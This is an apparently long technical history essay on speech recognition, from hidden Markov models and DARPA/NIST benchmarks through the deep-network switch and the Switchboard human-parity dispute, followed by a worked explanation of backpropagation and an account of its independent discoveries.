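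Until 1980, according to Rabiner, only IBM and Carnegie Mellon used HMMs for speech. That year the Institute for Defense Analyses invited selected researchers to a series of lectures on HMMs, and more laboratories adopted the method. According to Makhoul and Schwartz, HMMs were shown to be superior in about 1986, about eleven years after Dragon and nearly twenty after Baum's first papers. In *Hidden Markov Models for Speech Recognition*, Juang and Rabiner (1991) attribute the method's popularity to its precise statistical framework, its ready-made training algorithms and its flexibility. All three made the method easier to improve, and over twenty years that could matter more than a good first result.

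Reddy and his co-authors, including Baker, call statistical learning, together with computing power and large amounts of data, the main force behind the field's progress. Each of these three was of little use without the others. The same was true of the statistical framework and its later improvements, so dividing the credit is as hard here as in oil refining.

The history supports Yudkowsky's preference for general methods over accumulated special knowledge. Jelinek's group was "sure" that proper grammar would beat trigrams, and paid for a large collection of parsed sentences to prove it, yet trigrams remained standard for decades. In the 1980s, the linguist Geoffrey Pullum thought that accurate transcription of conversation would take forty or fifty years and would require machines to analyse syntax and meaning. Commenting on Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition*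 (2016), he admitted that he had been wrong about both. But the general method reached that level of accuracy only after a long series of improvements by many laboratories.

### The improvements that followed

The "oo" in "mood" sounds different from the "oo" in "cool" because of the consonants around it. A triphone model represents a phone together with its two neighbours, so the two vowels get separate models. With 50 phones there are 125,000 possible triphones, far too many to learn from the available recordings. Engineers therefore use parameter tying, which lets similar states share probabilities. A computer sorts the states into perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 groups, using criteria such as whether the next sound is nasal. Tying is mainly used to make triphones practical, so it has no clear gain of its own.

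Speaker adaptation adjusts the system to a particular voice. One form, vocal tract length normalisation, stretches or squeezes the frequencies by a single factor per speaker, since people with longer vocal tracts have lower resonances. Another, maximum likelihood linear regression (MLLR), shifts the acoustic model to fit a sample of the speaker's voice.

Discriminative training changes the goal of learning. Ordinary training raises the probability that the correct words would produce the recorded sound, but a wrong sentence could still score higher. One discriminative method instead maximises

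P(sound | correct words) × P(correct words) ÷ the sum of P(sound | W) × P(W) over all word sequences W

The fraction grows if the correct sentence becomes more probable or competing sentences become less probable. A later version, minimum phone error (MPE) training, gives a wrong sentence partial credit for its correct phones. IBM's fMPE uses the same goal to adjust the numbers that describe each frame.

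Several papers measured how much such changes helped. *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003) describes Cambridge University's 2002 system, and *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) describes IBM's 2004 system.

| Improvement | Word error before and after | Reduction | Source |
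|---|---|---|---|
| Triphones | not given | about 50% | Makhoul and Schwartz |
| Features for how the sound is changing | not given | about 50% | Makhoul and Schwartz |
| Triphones that cross word boundaries | not given | about 20% | Makhoul and Schwartz |
| Better estimates of rare sounds | not given | about 20% | Makhoul and Schwartz |
| Vocal tract length normalisation | 42.1% to 38.0% | 10% | Hain and colleagues |
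| Keeping only the most informative features | 35.1% to 33.3% | 5% | Hain and colleagues |
| MPE training | 33.3% to 30.1% | 10% | Hain and colleagues |
| fMPE, added to MPE | 20.6% to 19.2% | 7% | Chen and colleagues |
| Speaker adaptation by MLLR | about 1 point lower | 5% | Chen and colleagues |

The first four gains, from the 1980s and early 1990s, look fairly lumpy. If their effects multiplied, they would cut errors by a factor of 6.25, and the two halvings would account for 76% of that on a log scale. But Makhoul and Schwartz listed the most successful ideas, so the many smaller ones are missing.

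The second halving of errors came from adding the change from frame to frame to the numbers that described each frame. An HMM treats each frame as independent of the others once the state is known, so it largely misses how a sound changes over time. The idea was very modest, and the original numbers already contained the added information, but it reduced errors about as much as triphones did.

The later gains were much smaller. Between 1995 and 2004 the best reported error on telephone conversations fell from 43% to 15.2%. Vocal tract normalisation and MPE training each have a log share of about 10% of that fall, and none of the other later techniques in the table reaches 7%. The comparison is rough because the laboratories measured these gains on different tests, but it would have to be far off for any of these techniques to count as a breakthrough in performance.

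These techniques also overlapped a little, which is the opposite of Hanson's complementary innovations. In Cambridge's experiments, keeping only the most informative features cut the error rate by 1.8 percentage points with ordinary training but by only 1.3 with MPE.

More training data also helped, but less each time. When Cambridge tripled its training speech from 20 hours, the error rate fell by more than four percentage points, and tripling it again lowered the rate by another 1.6. Some of the first gain may have come from a better match with the test, since the smallest training set lacked a type of call that the test included.

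Error rates don't fully reflect how much faster computers contributed. Makhoul and Schwartz report that better search methods and faster machines together sped up recognition by several orders of magnitude. Researchers could then run a large experiment overnight and change the system the next day. Speed also determined what people could buy. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that Baker's company took 15 years to develop, succeeded because its simpler algorithms ran in real time on an ordinary desktop computer, not because it had a lower error rate. The program surely accounted for a larger share of the field's practical value than of the fall in errors.

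### The government tests

A second ARPA speech programme began in 1984, and from 1987 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplied standard tests. The first large test, Resource Management, consisted of sentences about naval ships, drawn from a 1,000-word vocabulary and read aloud in a quiet room. Laboratories competed every six to nine months and then shared their algorithms. Recognition errors in the programme fell fivefold in five years, or about 28% a year.

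Some of that progress was specific to the test. Quadrupling the training data halved the error, but the test sentences followed the same patterns as the training sentences. When researchers moved to articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, doubling the training data made no significant difference.

As error rates fell, programme managers gave the laboratories harder material. Good systems are hard to tell apart on an easy test, and read speech lacks the hesitations, background noise and poor telephone lines that a useful product must handle. On radio and television news, the lowest error rate was 27% in a 1995 pilot. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reported 13.5%, down from 16.2% the year before. IBM had the best score, but its lead over systems from Cambridge and a French laboratory was not statistically significant.

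The hardest of the long-running tests used telephone conversations. Many of the recordings came from Switchboard, a collection of calls in which strangers discussed a set topic.

| Year | Word error | System and test |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | about 78% | First published result on Switchboard |
| 1995 | about 50% | One team's improved system, on Switchboard |
| 1995 | 43% | A stronger HMM system, on Switchboard |
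| 2000 | 19.3% | Cambridge, on the official test for 2000 |
| 2002 | 23.9% | Cambridge, on the official test for 2002 |
| 2003 | 20.4% | Best system on the official test for 2003 |
| 2004 | 16.1% | IBM, on the test for 2003 |
| 2004 | 15.2% | IBM, on the official test for 2004 |

The first figure exaggerates the later progress, because the researchers used little of the available training data and were mainly interested in identifying topics and speakers. According to the abstract that Language Log reprints, the error rate was usually about 70% before it fell to 50%, and the fall came from more complex models, trigrams, triphones across word boundaries and additional training speech.

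Cambridge's error rate rose between 2000 and 2002 because the test changed. The 2002 test included mobile phone calls and a second collection of Switchboard recordings. When Hain and colleagues ran one version of their system on different kinds of call, its error rate was 19.3% on the original Switchboard collection and 35.8% on mobile calls. Proportionally, that gap is about six times the gain from MPE training. In *Toward Domain-Independent Conversational Speech Recognition* (2003), Kingsbury, Mangu and colleagues reported an error rate of 32.0% for an IBM system on a mixture of voicemail, conversations and meetings. A small difference between two years' results therefore means little unless the recordings were the same.

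The fall from 20.4% to 16.1% is more reliable because both systems transcribed the same calls. IBM combined new methods with about ten times as much training speech (2,100 hours). Its most original method, fMPE, accounts for roughly 30% of this improvement on a log scale, if its gain here matched the one in the earlier table.

Other teams advanced at nearly the same rate. *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English conversational telephone speech recognition system* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005) reports a 22.8% reduction in error in a year, to 13.5% on a different set of calls. On broadcast news, *The BBN RT04 English Broadcast News Transcription System* (Nguyen, Xiang and colleagues, 2005) reports a cut of about 22% and names extra training data as the largest cause. Three cuts of between 21% and 23% suggest that resources available to everyone mattered more than any laboratory's own discovery.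 They are weaker evidence of how long a secret insight would have kept its owner ahead, because these programmes encouraged laboratories to share what they learned.

### Whether the 2000s were a plateau

Speech recognition kept improving in the first half of the decade before neural networks took over, so the breakthrough did not end a decade-long plateau. Between 1995 and 2004, the error on telephone speech fell by an average of 11% a year, even though the tests became harder. Near the end of that period, IBM cut the error on the 2003 calls by 21%.

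The later years are less clear because the official tests changed again. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists telephone speech among the tests from 2002 to 2004, but the rounds of 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009 covered only meetings. Meetings are harder to transcribe, since people interrupt each other and often sit far from the microphone. A chart of official telephone results therefore stops in 2004, but this does not show that progress stopped then.

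The case for a plateau in ideas is stronger. In 2008 Gales and Young wrote that the basic framework had not changed significantly for a decade or more, though refinements within it had brought "steady and significant progress". But Zweig, in *Evolution of the Performance of Automatic Speech Recognition Algorithms*, described the systems of the time as brittle, because they did badly on kinds of speech they had not been trained on.

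They were also still far from human accuracy. One common estimate put human error on Switchboard at about 4%. By 2004, the laboratories had covered only 44% of the distance from 43% error to 4%, measured on a log scale. At the same average pace, they would have reached 4% in about 2016. Nobody can know whether the old acoustic models would have kept up that pace, because laboratories began replacing them with neural networks around 2010.

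## Speech recognition since the switch to deep neural networks

Between 2009 and 2012, researchers used a deep neural network to replace the part of the speech recogniser that judges how well a short stretch of sound fits each state of the hidden Markov model (HMM). They kept the HMM, the pronunciation dictionary and the language model. By 2017, the error rate on one set of Switchboard telephone calls had fallen from about 16% to 5.1%, and Microsoft had announced that its system transcribed them as well as professionals did.

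### What the network replaced

Until then, most recognisers scored sounds with Gaussian mixtures. A Gaussian is a bell curve, and a mixture adds several of them together to cover the range of sounds that a state can produce:

P(frame | state) = c₁ × N₁(frame) + c₂ × N₂(frame) + …

Each N is a bell curve with its own centre and width, and the weights c add up to 1. One Switchboard system had 40 curves for each of 9,304 states, or about 370,000 in total.

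Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, argue that Gaussian mixtures are an inefficient way to model speech. Their paper gives the shared view of groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. They compare the problem to describing points close to the surface of a sphere, which takes only a few numbers with the right kind of model but a very large number of bell curves with a mixture. They think speech has a similarly simple structure, because speakers produce it by varying a fairly small number of things. Gaussian mixtures also gain little from being given several frames at once, since the usual kind works best when its inputs are unrelated, and neighbouring frames are very similar.

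The network typically looks at 11 frames together and estimates the probability that the middle one belongs to each HMM state. The HMM needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to

P(state | sound) ÷ P(state)

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.4 to a state for silence, which makes up 20% of the training frames, and 0.2 to a state for "t", which makes up 1%. Dividing each probability by the state's share of the frames gives a score of 2 for silence and 20 for "t", so the sound is much better evidence for "t", even though silence has the higher probability.

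To learn this, the network needs the correct state for every frame of its training speech. The researchers got these labels from a Gaussian recogniser, which lined up each recording with its transcript. The better this older system was, the fewer errors the network made. The network also used the tied triphone states that engineers had developed for Gaussian mixtures. Reddy and his co-authors say the great advantage of the combined design was that researchers could directly reuse decades of earlier work.

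### Why neural networks had not won in the 1990s

The combination of neural networks and HMMs was about twenty years old by then. In *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2012), Dahl, Yu and colleagues trace it to around 1990 and say it looked promising for large vocabularies in the mid-1990s. It beat Gaussian mixtures slightly on some tasks.

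Those early networks usually had one hidden layer between the input and the output. Researchers lacked the computers and the training methods to use many layers on large amounts of speech. Most networks also predicted plain phones without taking the neighbouring sounds into account, so they lacked the large gain that triphones had brought.

Gaussian mixtures were also easy to train across many computers and to adapt to a new speaker. Discriminative training then made them more accurate. In Microsoft's *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*, Dong Yu, a speech researcher there, says that the mixtures outperformed neural networks on large vocabularies from then on. Around 1999, many researchers stopped using networks to score states and instead used them to supply extra input to a Gaussian system, which let them keep the tools the field had built for HMMs.

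So the 2009 idea was not new, and its first version had done worse than a competing method that kept improving. A forecaster in 2000 could reasonably have concluded that neural networks had failed at speech recognition.

### The first experiments

Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, tested deep networks on TIMIT, a small collection of recordings often used to try out new methods. They trained the networks on 462 speakers, tested them on 24 others, and counted errors in phones rather than words. Their best network had four hidden layers of 2,048 units and a smaller fifth layer. It got 23.0% of phones wrong, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier method.

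Before training the network to recognise sounds, the researchers pretrained it one layer at a time. Each layer learned to model the patterns in the layer below, without using labels for the sounds. They then trained the whole network on the labelled frames by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributes to the error. Going from one hidden layer to two clearly reduced the error, but beyond four layers the test error stayed between 23% and 24%.

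This was a modest start, with 6% fewer errors than before. Hinton and colleagues note that another group got a similar improvement on TIMIT with the best conventional methods at about the same time. They also warn that gains on TIMIT often don't carry over to larger tasks.

George Dahl then interned at Microsoft in 2010 and helped apply the method to voice searches on mobile phones. With 24 hours of training speech, the deep network got 69.6% of test sentences entirely right, compared with 63.8% for a Gaussian system with discriminative training. The network now predicted tied triphone states, which the team found crucial.

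The largest gain came on telephone conversations. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) reduced the word error rate by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%, on calls from the official 2003 evaluation. The old and new systems were trained on the same 309 hours of speech, and neither adapted to the speaker.

Hinton and colleagues report the intermediate results, which show that the switch itself consisted of several steps.

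| System | Word error on the 2003 calls |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, seeing one frame | 29.4% |
| The same, also seeing five frames on each side | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers, with pretraining | 19.6% |
| More accurate labels for the training frames | 18.6% |
| About two thirds of the weights removed | 18.5% |

With one frame and one hidden layer, the network did worse than the method it was meant to replace. Adding neighbouring frames made it slightly better, and adding more layers then cut errors by 24%, the largest improvement in the table.

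Pretraining, the newest idea in the system, mattered least. It lowered the error rate on this task by less than one percentage point, and researchers soon found that carefully chosen random starting weights worked nearly as well when they had plenty of labelled speech. Hinton and colleagues concluded in retrospect that most of the gain came from using neighbouring frames and tied triphone states. But pretraining's early successes had revived interest in deep networks for speech, so it may have contributed more to the history of speech recognition than its small effect on the error rate suggests.

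The gain also varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Training speech for the network | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 309 hours | 27.4% | 18.5% | 33% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 hours | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (sentences with an error) | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
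| Broadcast news | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

One likely reason is that the older systems differed in quality. For broadcast news, IBM compared the network with a Gaussian mixture system that already used speaker adaptation and discriminative training, which left little room for improvement. The telephone comparison used a much simpler Gaussian system. A Gaussian system with speaker adaptation, several passes over each call and 2,000 hours of training speech had an error rate of 18.6% on the same calls, almost the same as the network's.

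The switch to deep neural networks hardly moved the record at first. IBM's full system had reached an error rate of 16.1% on the official 2003 test in 2004, so the network's 18.5% on calls from that test was probably not a record. But researchers were impressed that the network did so well with so little data and so few refinements, which suggested that there was much more to gain.

### From 16% to 5.1%

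The first deep network had an error rate of 16.1% on the Switchboard calls from the official test of 2000. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016, revised February 2017) reports 5.8% for Microsoft's system on the same calls, though the company's announcements give 5.9%. Microsoft reached 5.1% later in 2017.

Xiong and colleagues attribute their progress to "careful engineering and optimization of convolutional and recurrent neural networks", and add that the basic structures had long been well known. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detector at many positions in its input. A recurrent network reads its input in order and carries information forward from one step to the next.

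Their tables make it possible to follow most of the fall step by step.

| Change | Word error | Log share of the fall since 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| More training speech and other changes to the plain network | 16.1% to 13.4% | 16% |
| A summary of each speaker's voice as extra input | 13.4% to 11.5% | 13% |
| Discriminative training on whole sentences | 11.5% to 10.2% | 10% |
| A convolutional network with 49 layers | 10.2% to 8.6% | 15% |
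| Neural language models | 8.6% to 6.6% | 23% |
| Combining several recognisers | 6.6% to 5.8% | 11% |
| Microsoft's further changes in 2017 | 5.8% to 5.1% | 11% |

The first row is less certain than the others because it compares systems from two different laboratories. The shares also depend on the order of the steps, because the techniques overlap. For example, the voice summary cut errors by 14% in the plain network but only 4% in a recurrent one.

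Even so, each row accounts for less than a quarter of the fall, and the largest combines several smaller steps. Adding a recurrent language model to the usual counts of word sequences lowered the error from 8.6% to 7.6%. Training it on web text as well lowered the error by another 0.2 points. Models that process the sentence backwards also helped, as did replacing the recurrent networks with a type that retains information about earlier words for longer.

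Several of the steps were older than the switch. Speaker adaptation and discriminative training had already improved Gaussian recognisers, and researchers proposed this form of discriminative training in 1986. The 49-layer network is a residual network, a design from image recognition.

Combining recognisers needed no new idea either. Xiong and colleagues trained four versions of one recurrent network that differed only in settings such as the number of states. Combining the four versions reduced the error rate to 6.0%, from between 6.7% and 7.0% for each version alone.

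Training the 49-layer network on 2,000 hours of speech instead of 300 reduced errors by 14%, less than one might expect.

The more accurate network needed far more computation. On an ordinary processor, the 49-layer network took 11.7 seconds to process each second of speech, more than 200 times as long as a plain deep network. A graphics processor took 0.15 seconds. Training on 2,000 hours of speech would have taken months, but Microsoft reduced this to between one and three weeks by splitting the work among many processors and sending only one bit for each correction to a weight. This method is not listed in the table of error rates, but the researchers say that the work would not have been feasible without it.

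IBM soon overtook Microsoft. Speech Technology's *IBM Speech Recognition Nears Human Rate* reports that IBM reached an error rate of 5.5%, down from 6.9% a year earlier. Microsoft then retook the lead with 5.1%, after adding another type of network and a language model that used the whole conversation so far. Both companies published their methods, so these short leads, like those in the government tests, are weak evidence of how long a secret would have lasted.

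### The dispute over human parity

Microsoft's claim to have matched people depended on the human error rate, which nobody had measured carefully on these recordings. Researchers often cited a figure of 4%, but Xiong and colleagues traced it to a "personal communication" with no study behind it. To get a better figure, they added the test calls to the recordings that a commercial firm transcribed for Microsoft every week, without telling the transcribers. One person typed each transcript and a second corrected it. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9% on the Switchboard calls and 11.3% on CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%.

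IBM had people transcribe the Switchboard calls more carefully and got a human error rate of 5.1%. By that standard, neither its own system, at 5.5%, nor Microsoft's earlier one had matched human accuracy. An older study of different calls had found error rates of 4.1% to 4.5% when people took extreme care, so human accuracy is a range that depends partly on how carefully people transcribe. Using 5.1% instead of 5.9% as the human error rate has little effect on the date of the milestone, because at the pace of 2011 to 2017, systems would take about nine months to improve by that much.

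The kinds of error also differed. On the Switchboard calls, Microsoft's system put a wrong word in place of 3.3% of the words, compared with 2.6% for the transcribers, who more often left words out. Their most common error was omitting "I". The difference in wrong words was larger on the CallHome calls, 6.5% against 4.1%. A wrong word can mislead the reader more than a missing "I", so equal error rates did not necessarily mean equally useful transcripts. But part of the system's disadvantage came from confusing "uh" with "uh-huh", which is often harmless and may have resulted from inconsistent labels in the training data.

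*Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) objects more broadly that the test was too narrow to support the claim. The speakers were native English speakers, mostly American, with little background noise and a separate recording for each side of the call. The essay compares the claim to saying that a self-driving car drives as well as a person after testing it in one town on a sunny day without traffic. Recognisers got much worse in a noisy car, where people could still follow each other. Microsoft's own 2017 announcement listed noise, distant microphones, accents and languages with little training data as unsolved problems.

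The essay also objects that the record-breaking systems were impractical, which is the stronger objection because it concerns what a user could do with them. Their recurrent networks read each sentence in both directions, so they could not begin until the speaker had finished. Combining several recognisers took two to eight times as much computation for a gain of perhaps 1% or 2%. Products would often leave out such steps, so the record improved faster than the practical value of speech recognition did.

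### After Switchboard

The networks of 2011 replaced only one part of the recogniser. In an end-to-end system, one network does nearly the whole job, turning sound directly into letters or pieces of words without an HMM or pronunciation dictionary. It learns the alignment between sound and text by itself. An early example was Deep Speech 2, described by the Chinese company Baidu in 2015. It transcribed carefully read newspaper text as accurately as people did, but was much less accurate than they were on noisy recordings.

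The new method no longer needed the old Gaussian system to label the frames. It also needed far less expert knowledge for each language, as Yudkowsky's preference for general methods would suggest, but it needed more speech. According to *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, American English alone required more than 5,000 hours of transcribed speech, and it was doubtful that anyone could collect enough for every accent and language.

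OpenAI avoided much of this problem with Whisper, released in 2022. It trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet that already had transcripts. This data is weakly labelled, meaning that many of the transcripts contain mistakes. The network was a Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Whisper's error rate on a standard test of audiobook recordings was 2.7%, the same as that of a rival system trained specifically on audiobooks. On a range of other recordings, Whisper's error rate averaged about 13% and the rival's about 29%. The standard test alone would have shown no progress, although the system had become far more useful.

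Error rates still depend heavily on the recording. In mid-2025, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, which joins a speech network to a language model, had the lowest average error rate on a public leaderboard of English speech recognisers, at 5.6%. Its error rate was under 2% on clearly read audiobooks but about 10% on meetings and on companies' earnings calls. Language models also bring a new kind of failure. Whisper has sometimes produced fluent sentences that nobody spoke, which are harder to notice than the nonsense a Gaussian recogniser usually produced when it got a word wrong.

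### Dividing the credit

Between 1995 and 2017, the best reported error rate on telephone conversations fell from 43% to 5.1%. It had already reached 15.2% by 2004, while recognisers still used Gaussian mixtures. The log share of that earlier period is

log(43 ÷ 15.2) ÷ log(43 ÷ 5.1) = 49%

so about half of the improvement came before deep networks. The same calculation for the switch of 2011, using its matched comparison, gives

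log(27.4 ÷ 18.5) ÷ log(43 ÷ 5.1) = 18%

In *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Seide (2013) called the switch to deep neural networks arguably the largest gain from a single technology in speech recognition. Seide put the reduction in errors by then at over 40%. Triphones had halved errors in the 1980s, but on much easier speech. Hinton and colleagues thought the biggest advance was the training algorithm for HMMs, introduced almost four decades earlier.

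The 18% figure is probably too high, because the comparison left out refinements that the best Gaussian systems already had. If the gain on telephone calls had been as small as IBM's on broadcast news, the share would be 3%. The extra layers alone, without the neighbouring frames and better labels, account for 13% on the more generous comparison.

The shares also add up to 121%, because the fall from 16.1% to 5.1% after 2011 is 54% of the total, on top of the 49% and the 18%. They overlap because the network of 2011 improved on a plain Gaussian system, not on the record of 2004. The use of different recordings adds to the uncertainty. The recognisers of 2011 made about 13% fewer errors on the 2000 test calls than on those of 2003, so the 5.1% might have been nearly 6% on the 2003 calls. That would raise the share of the years before 2004 to about 52%, which would not change the overall picture.

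The switch had a clearer effect on the pace of improvement. Errors fell by an average of 11% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 17% a year from 2011 to 2017. But if the earlier pace had continued from 2004, the error rate would have reached 5.1% in about 2013 or 2014, several years before it did. Deep networks may therefore have restored the earlier trend rather than exceeded it. The last major refinements to Gaussian mixtures brought only small gains, so the mixtures probably could not have sustained that trend alone.

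Crediting the switch with only its immediate gain leaves about 82% of the progress to other work, which supports Hanson's claim about where the value lies. This count is too strict, because the later networks depended on the switch. Someone on Yudkowsky's side could credit the switch with the whole fall in errors after 2004, since nearly all the later steps improved a neural network. That is too generous, because speaker adaptation, discriminative training and extra data had helped Gaussian systems too. It would split the progress about evenly between the switch and other work, leaving Hanson's claim undecided. The history gives less support to the idea that small steps make the future easy to predict. A forecaster in 2011 could have measured the network's immediate gain fairly accurately, but would have had no good way to know that errors would fall by another two thirds in six years.

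## Backpropagation: how it works and how it was discovered

The deep networks that took over speech recognition were trained with backpropagation, as are today's language models. Backpropagation computes, in a single backward pass, how a network's error depends on each of its weights. Few advances in AI have a better claim to be a breakthrough, but several people, some working in fields unrelated to AI, had found the method before the researchers who made it famous.

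### One training step in numbers

To improve a network, a training program must calculate, for each weight, how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight were increased slightly. This rate is the derivative of the error with respect to that weight, and the list of all the derivatives is the gradient. Gradient descent uses the gradient to set the direction and size of each weight's adjustment.

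A very small network is enough to show how this works. It has one input x, one hidden unit and one output y. A weight w₁ leads from the input to the hidden unit, and a weight w₂ leads from there to the output. The hidden unit computes z = w₁ × x and then applies the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

h = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The output is y = w₂ × h, and the error is E = ½ × (y − target)². Suppose x is 2, the target is 1, and the weights are w₁ = 0.7 and w₂ = 0.5.

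1. Forward pass: z = 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so h = 0.802 and y = 0.5 × 0.802 = 0.401.
2. Error: the output is 0.599 too low, so E = ½ × 0.599² = 0.179.
3. Backward pass to w₂: if y rises slightly, E changes by y − target = −0.599 times as much. If w₂ rises slightly, y rises by h = 0.802 times as much. The derivative for w₂ is the product, −0.480.
4. Backward pass to w₁: this weight affects the error through z, then h, then y. By the chain rule of calculus, the rates along such a path multiply. When w₁ rises, z rises x = 2 times as fast, h rises h × (1 − h) = 0.159 times as fast as z, and y rises w₂ = 0.5 times as fast as h. The derivative for w₁ is −0.599 × 0.5 × 0.159 × 2 = −0.095.
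5. Weight update: the program subtracts each derivative, multiplied by a step size of 0.5, from its weight. This raises w₁ to 0.748 and w₂ to 0.740.

With the new weights, the output is 0.605 and the error is 0.078, less than half its previous value. Running the network forward again with only w₁ changed, from 0.70 to 0.71, confirms the derivative for that weight. The error falls by 0.00094, a rate of about −0.094.

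The calculations for both weights start from the same number, −0.599. In a larger network this kind of reuse saves an enormous amount of work. Each unit gets an error signal, which measures how fast the error changes with the unit's total input. A hidden unit usually feeds several others, so its signal adds up the effects through all of them:

signal of a unit = slope of its function × sum of (weight × signal) over the units it feeds

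derivative for a weight = signal of the unit it leads to × output of the unit it comes from

Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) explains that the algorithm computes each unit's error signal once and reuses it for all the weights leading into that unit.

### How large a step it was

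Leibniz wrote down the chain rule in 1676. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, the computer scientist Schmidhuber (2022) defines backpropagation as the efficient way to apply that rule to a large network. He disagrees with people who say that backpropagation is just the chain rule, noting that there are many inefficient ways to apply it.

In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units each and a single output, 100⁹ paths, or a billion billion, lead from each unit in the first hidden layer to the output. The obvious way to find one such unit's effect on the output is to multiply the rates along each path and add up the results. The backward pass gets the same answer by using each of the roughly 90,000 connections beyond the first hidden layer once.

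Another way to get the gradient is to test each weight separately, as in the check on w₁ above. For n weights, this takes one forward pass to measure the error and n more to see how changing each weight affects it. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) reports that the backward method obtains all n derivatives with less than six times the computation needed to evaluate the function once, and typically with two or three times.

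| Number of weights | Forward passes, testing one weight at a time | Typical cost of backpropagation, in forward passes | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the example above) | 3 | 2 to 3 | little or none |
| 18,629 (NETtalk, a network of the 1980s) | 18,630 | 2 to 3 | about 6,200 to 9,300 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 2 to 3 | about 330,000 to 500,000 times |

If one forward pass through the million-weight network takes a millisecond, a single update takes about 17 minutes by testing each weight separately and two or three milliseconds by backpropagation. At those rates, 100,000 updates take about three years with separate tests and about four minutes with backpropagation. Computer speed would have to double 18 or 19 times to produce the same speedup.

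Baydin and colleagues also timed the methods on a formula from physics with up to 50 variables. As the number of variables rose from 8 to 50, the time needed for separate tests rose from about 7 to 29 times that of the formula itself, while the backward method stayed at about twice. A third method, forward mode, carries exact derivatives forward from one variable at a time, so it also needs n passes. The large speedup therefore comes from working backwards, not from using calculus in place of trial and error.

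The backward pass uses the results of the forward pass, such as h in the example, in reverse order, so the program must keep them in memory. To use less memory, it can store only some of them and recompute the rest.

Backpropagation is therefore a breakthrough in one exact sense, because it reduces the computation needed for an exact gradient by a factor proportional to the size of the network. But this saving doesn't measure what trained networks can do, and it is relative to a method that nobody would seriously have used on a million weights.

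Backpropagation's practical rival in the early 1980s was the Boltzmann machine, a network of units that switch on and off at random and learn from how often pairs of them are on together. Terrence Sejnowski, one of its inventors, tried backpropagation in 1983 and found it about ten times faster, and more accurate if he let it run longer. A tenfold speedup is large, but far smaller than a factor of 330,000. Much of backpropagation's advantage appeared only once people could run bigger networks.

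### Control theory, rounding errors and neurons

By about 1960, the engineers Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson had the central idea of backpropagation, which is to work backwards from the final result to find how each earlier choice affected it. Suppose a controller must choose a car's acceleration at every moment so that it stops at the right place without wasting fuel. The car's position and speed depend on their values a moment earlier and on the controller's choice, much as each layer of a network depends on the layer before it and on its weights.

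Schmidhuber's earlier survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), describes what each of the later researchers added. The table combines this account with the history by Baydin and colleagues.

| Who | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Kelley, 1960, and Bryson, 1961 | Gradients for control systems with many stages, computed backwards | Neural networks, and explicit treatment of sparse connections and links that skip a stage |
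| Stuart Dreyfus, 1962 | A simpler derivation from the chain rule alone | Neural networks and sparse connections |
| Seppo Linnainmaa, 1970 | The efficient method for any network of calculations, with computer code | Any mention of neural networks |
| Paul Werbos, 1974 | A formal general version and a preliminary discussion of neural networks | A full application to neural networks |
| Werbos, 1981–82 | The first specific application to neural networks | Wide attention |
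| David Parker and Yann LeCun, 1985 | Closely related methods for neural networks | Priority and wide attention |
| David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, 1986 | Experiments in which hidden units learned useful features, and many readers | Priority |

The researchers who built neural networks in the 1960s needed the method most, but they missed it. Frank Rosenblatt wrote about "back-propagating" errors in 1962, but he meant rules of thumb for guessing what the hidden units should have done. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained a single layer by gradient descent, then spent years trying to train two layers by other means.

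The main obstacle was their units, which switched abruptly from 0 to 1 at a threshold because researchers thought real neurons did. The slope of such a function is zero everywhere except at the threshold. If the hidden unit in the example worked this way, the 0.159 in step 4 would be zero, and so would the derivative for w₁. The program could not use that derivative to determine which way to change the weight. Widrow later said that backpropagation needs a smooth function and that nobody in his field knew this at the time.

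Linnainmaa developed the method to study rounding errors. A computer rounds the result of every step in a long calculation, and he wanted to know how much each small error affected the final answer. The mathematics is the same if we replace "rounding error at this step" with "small change in this weight". *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) reports that the idea came to Linnainmaa on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park. He did not promote it as an efficient way to compute gradients, and few people noticed it. His thesis was in Finnish, and some of its results appeared in English only in 1976.

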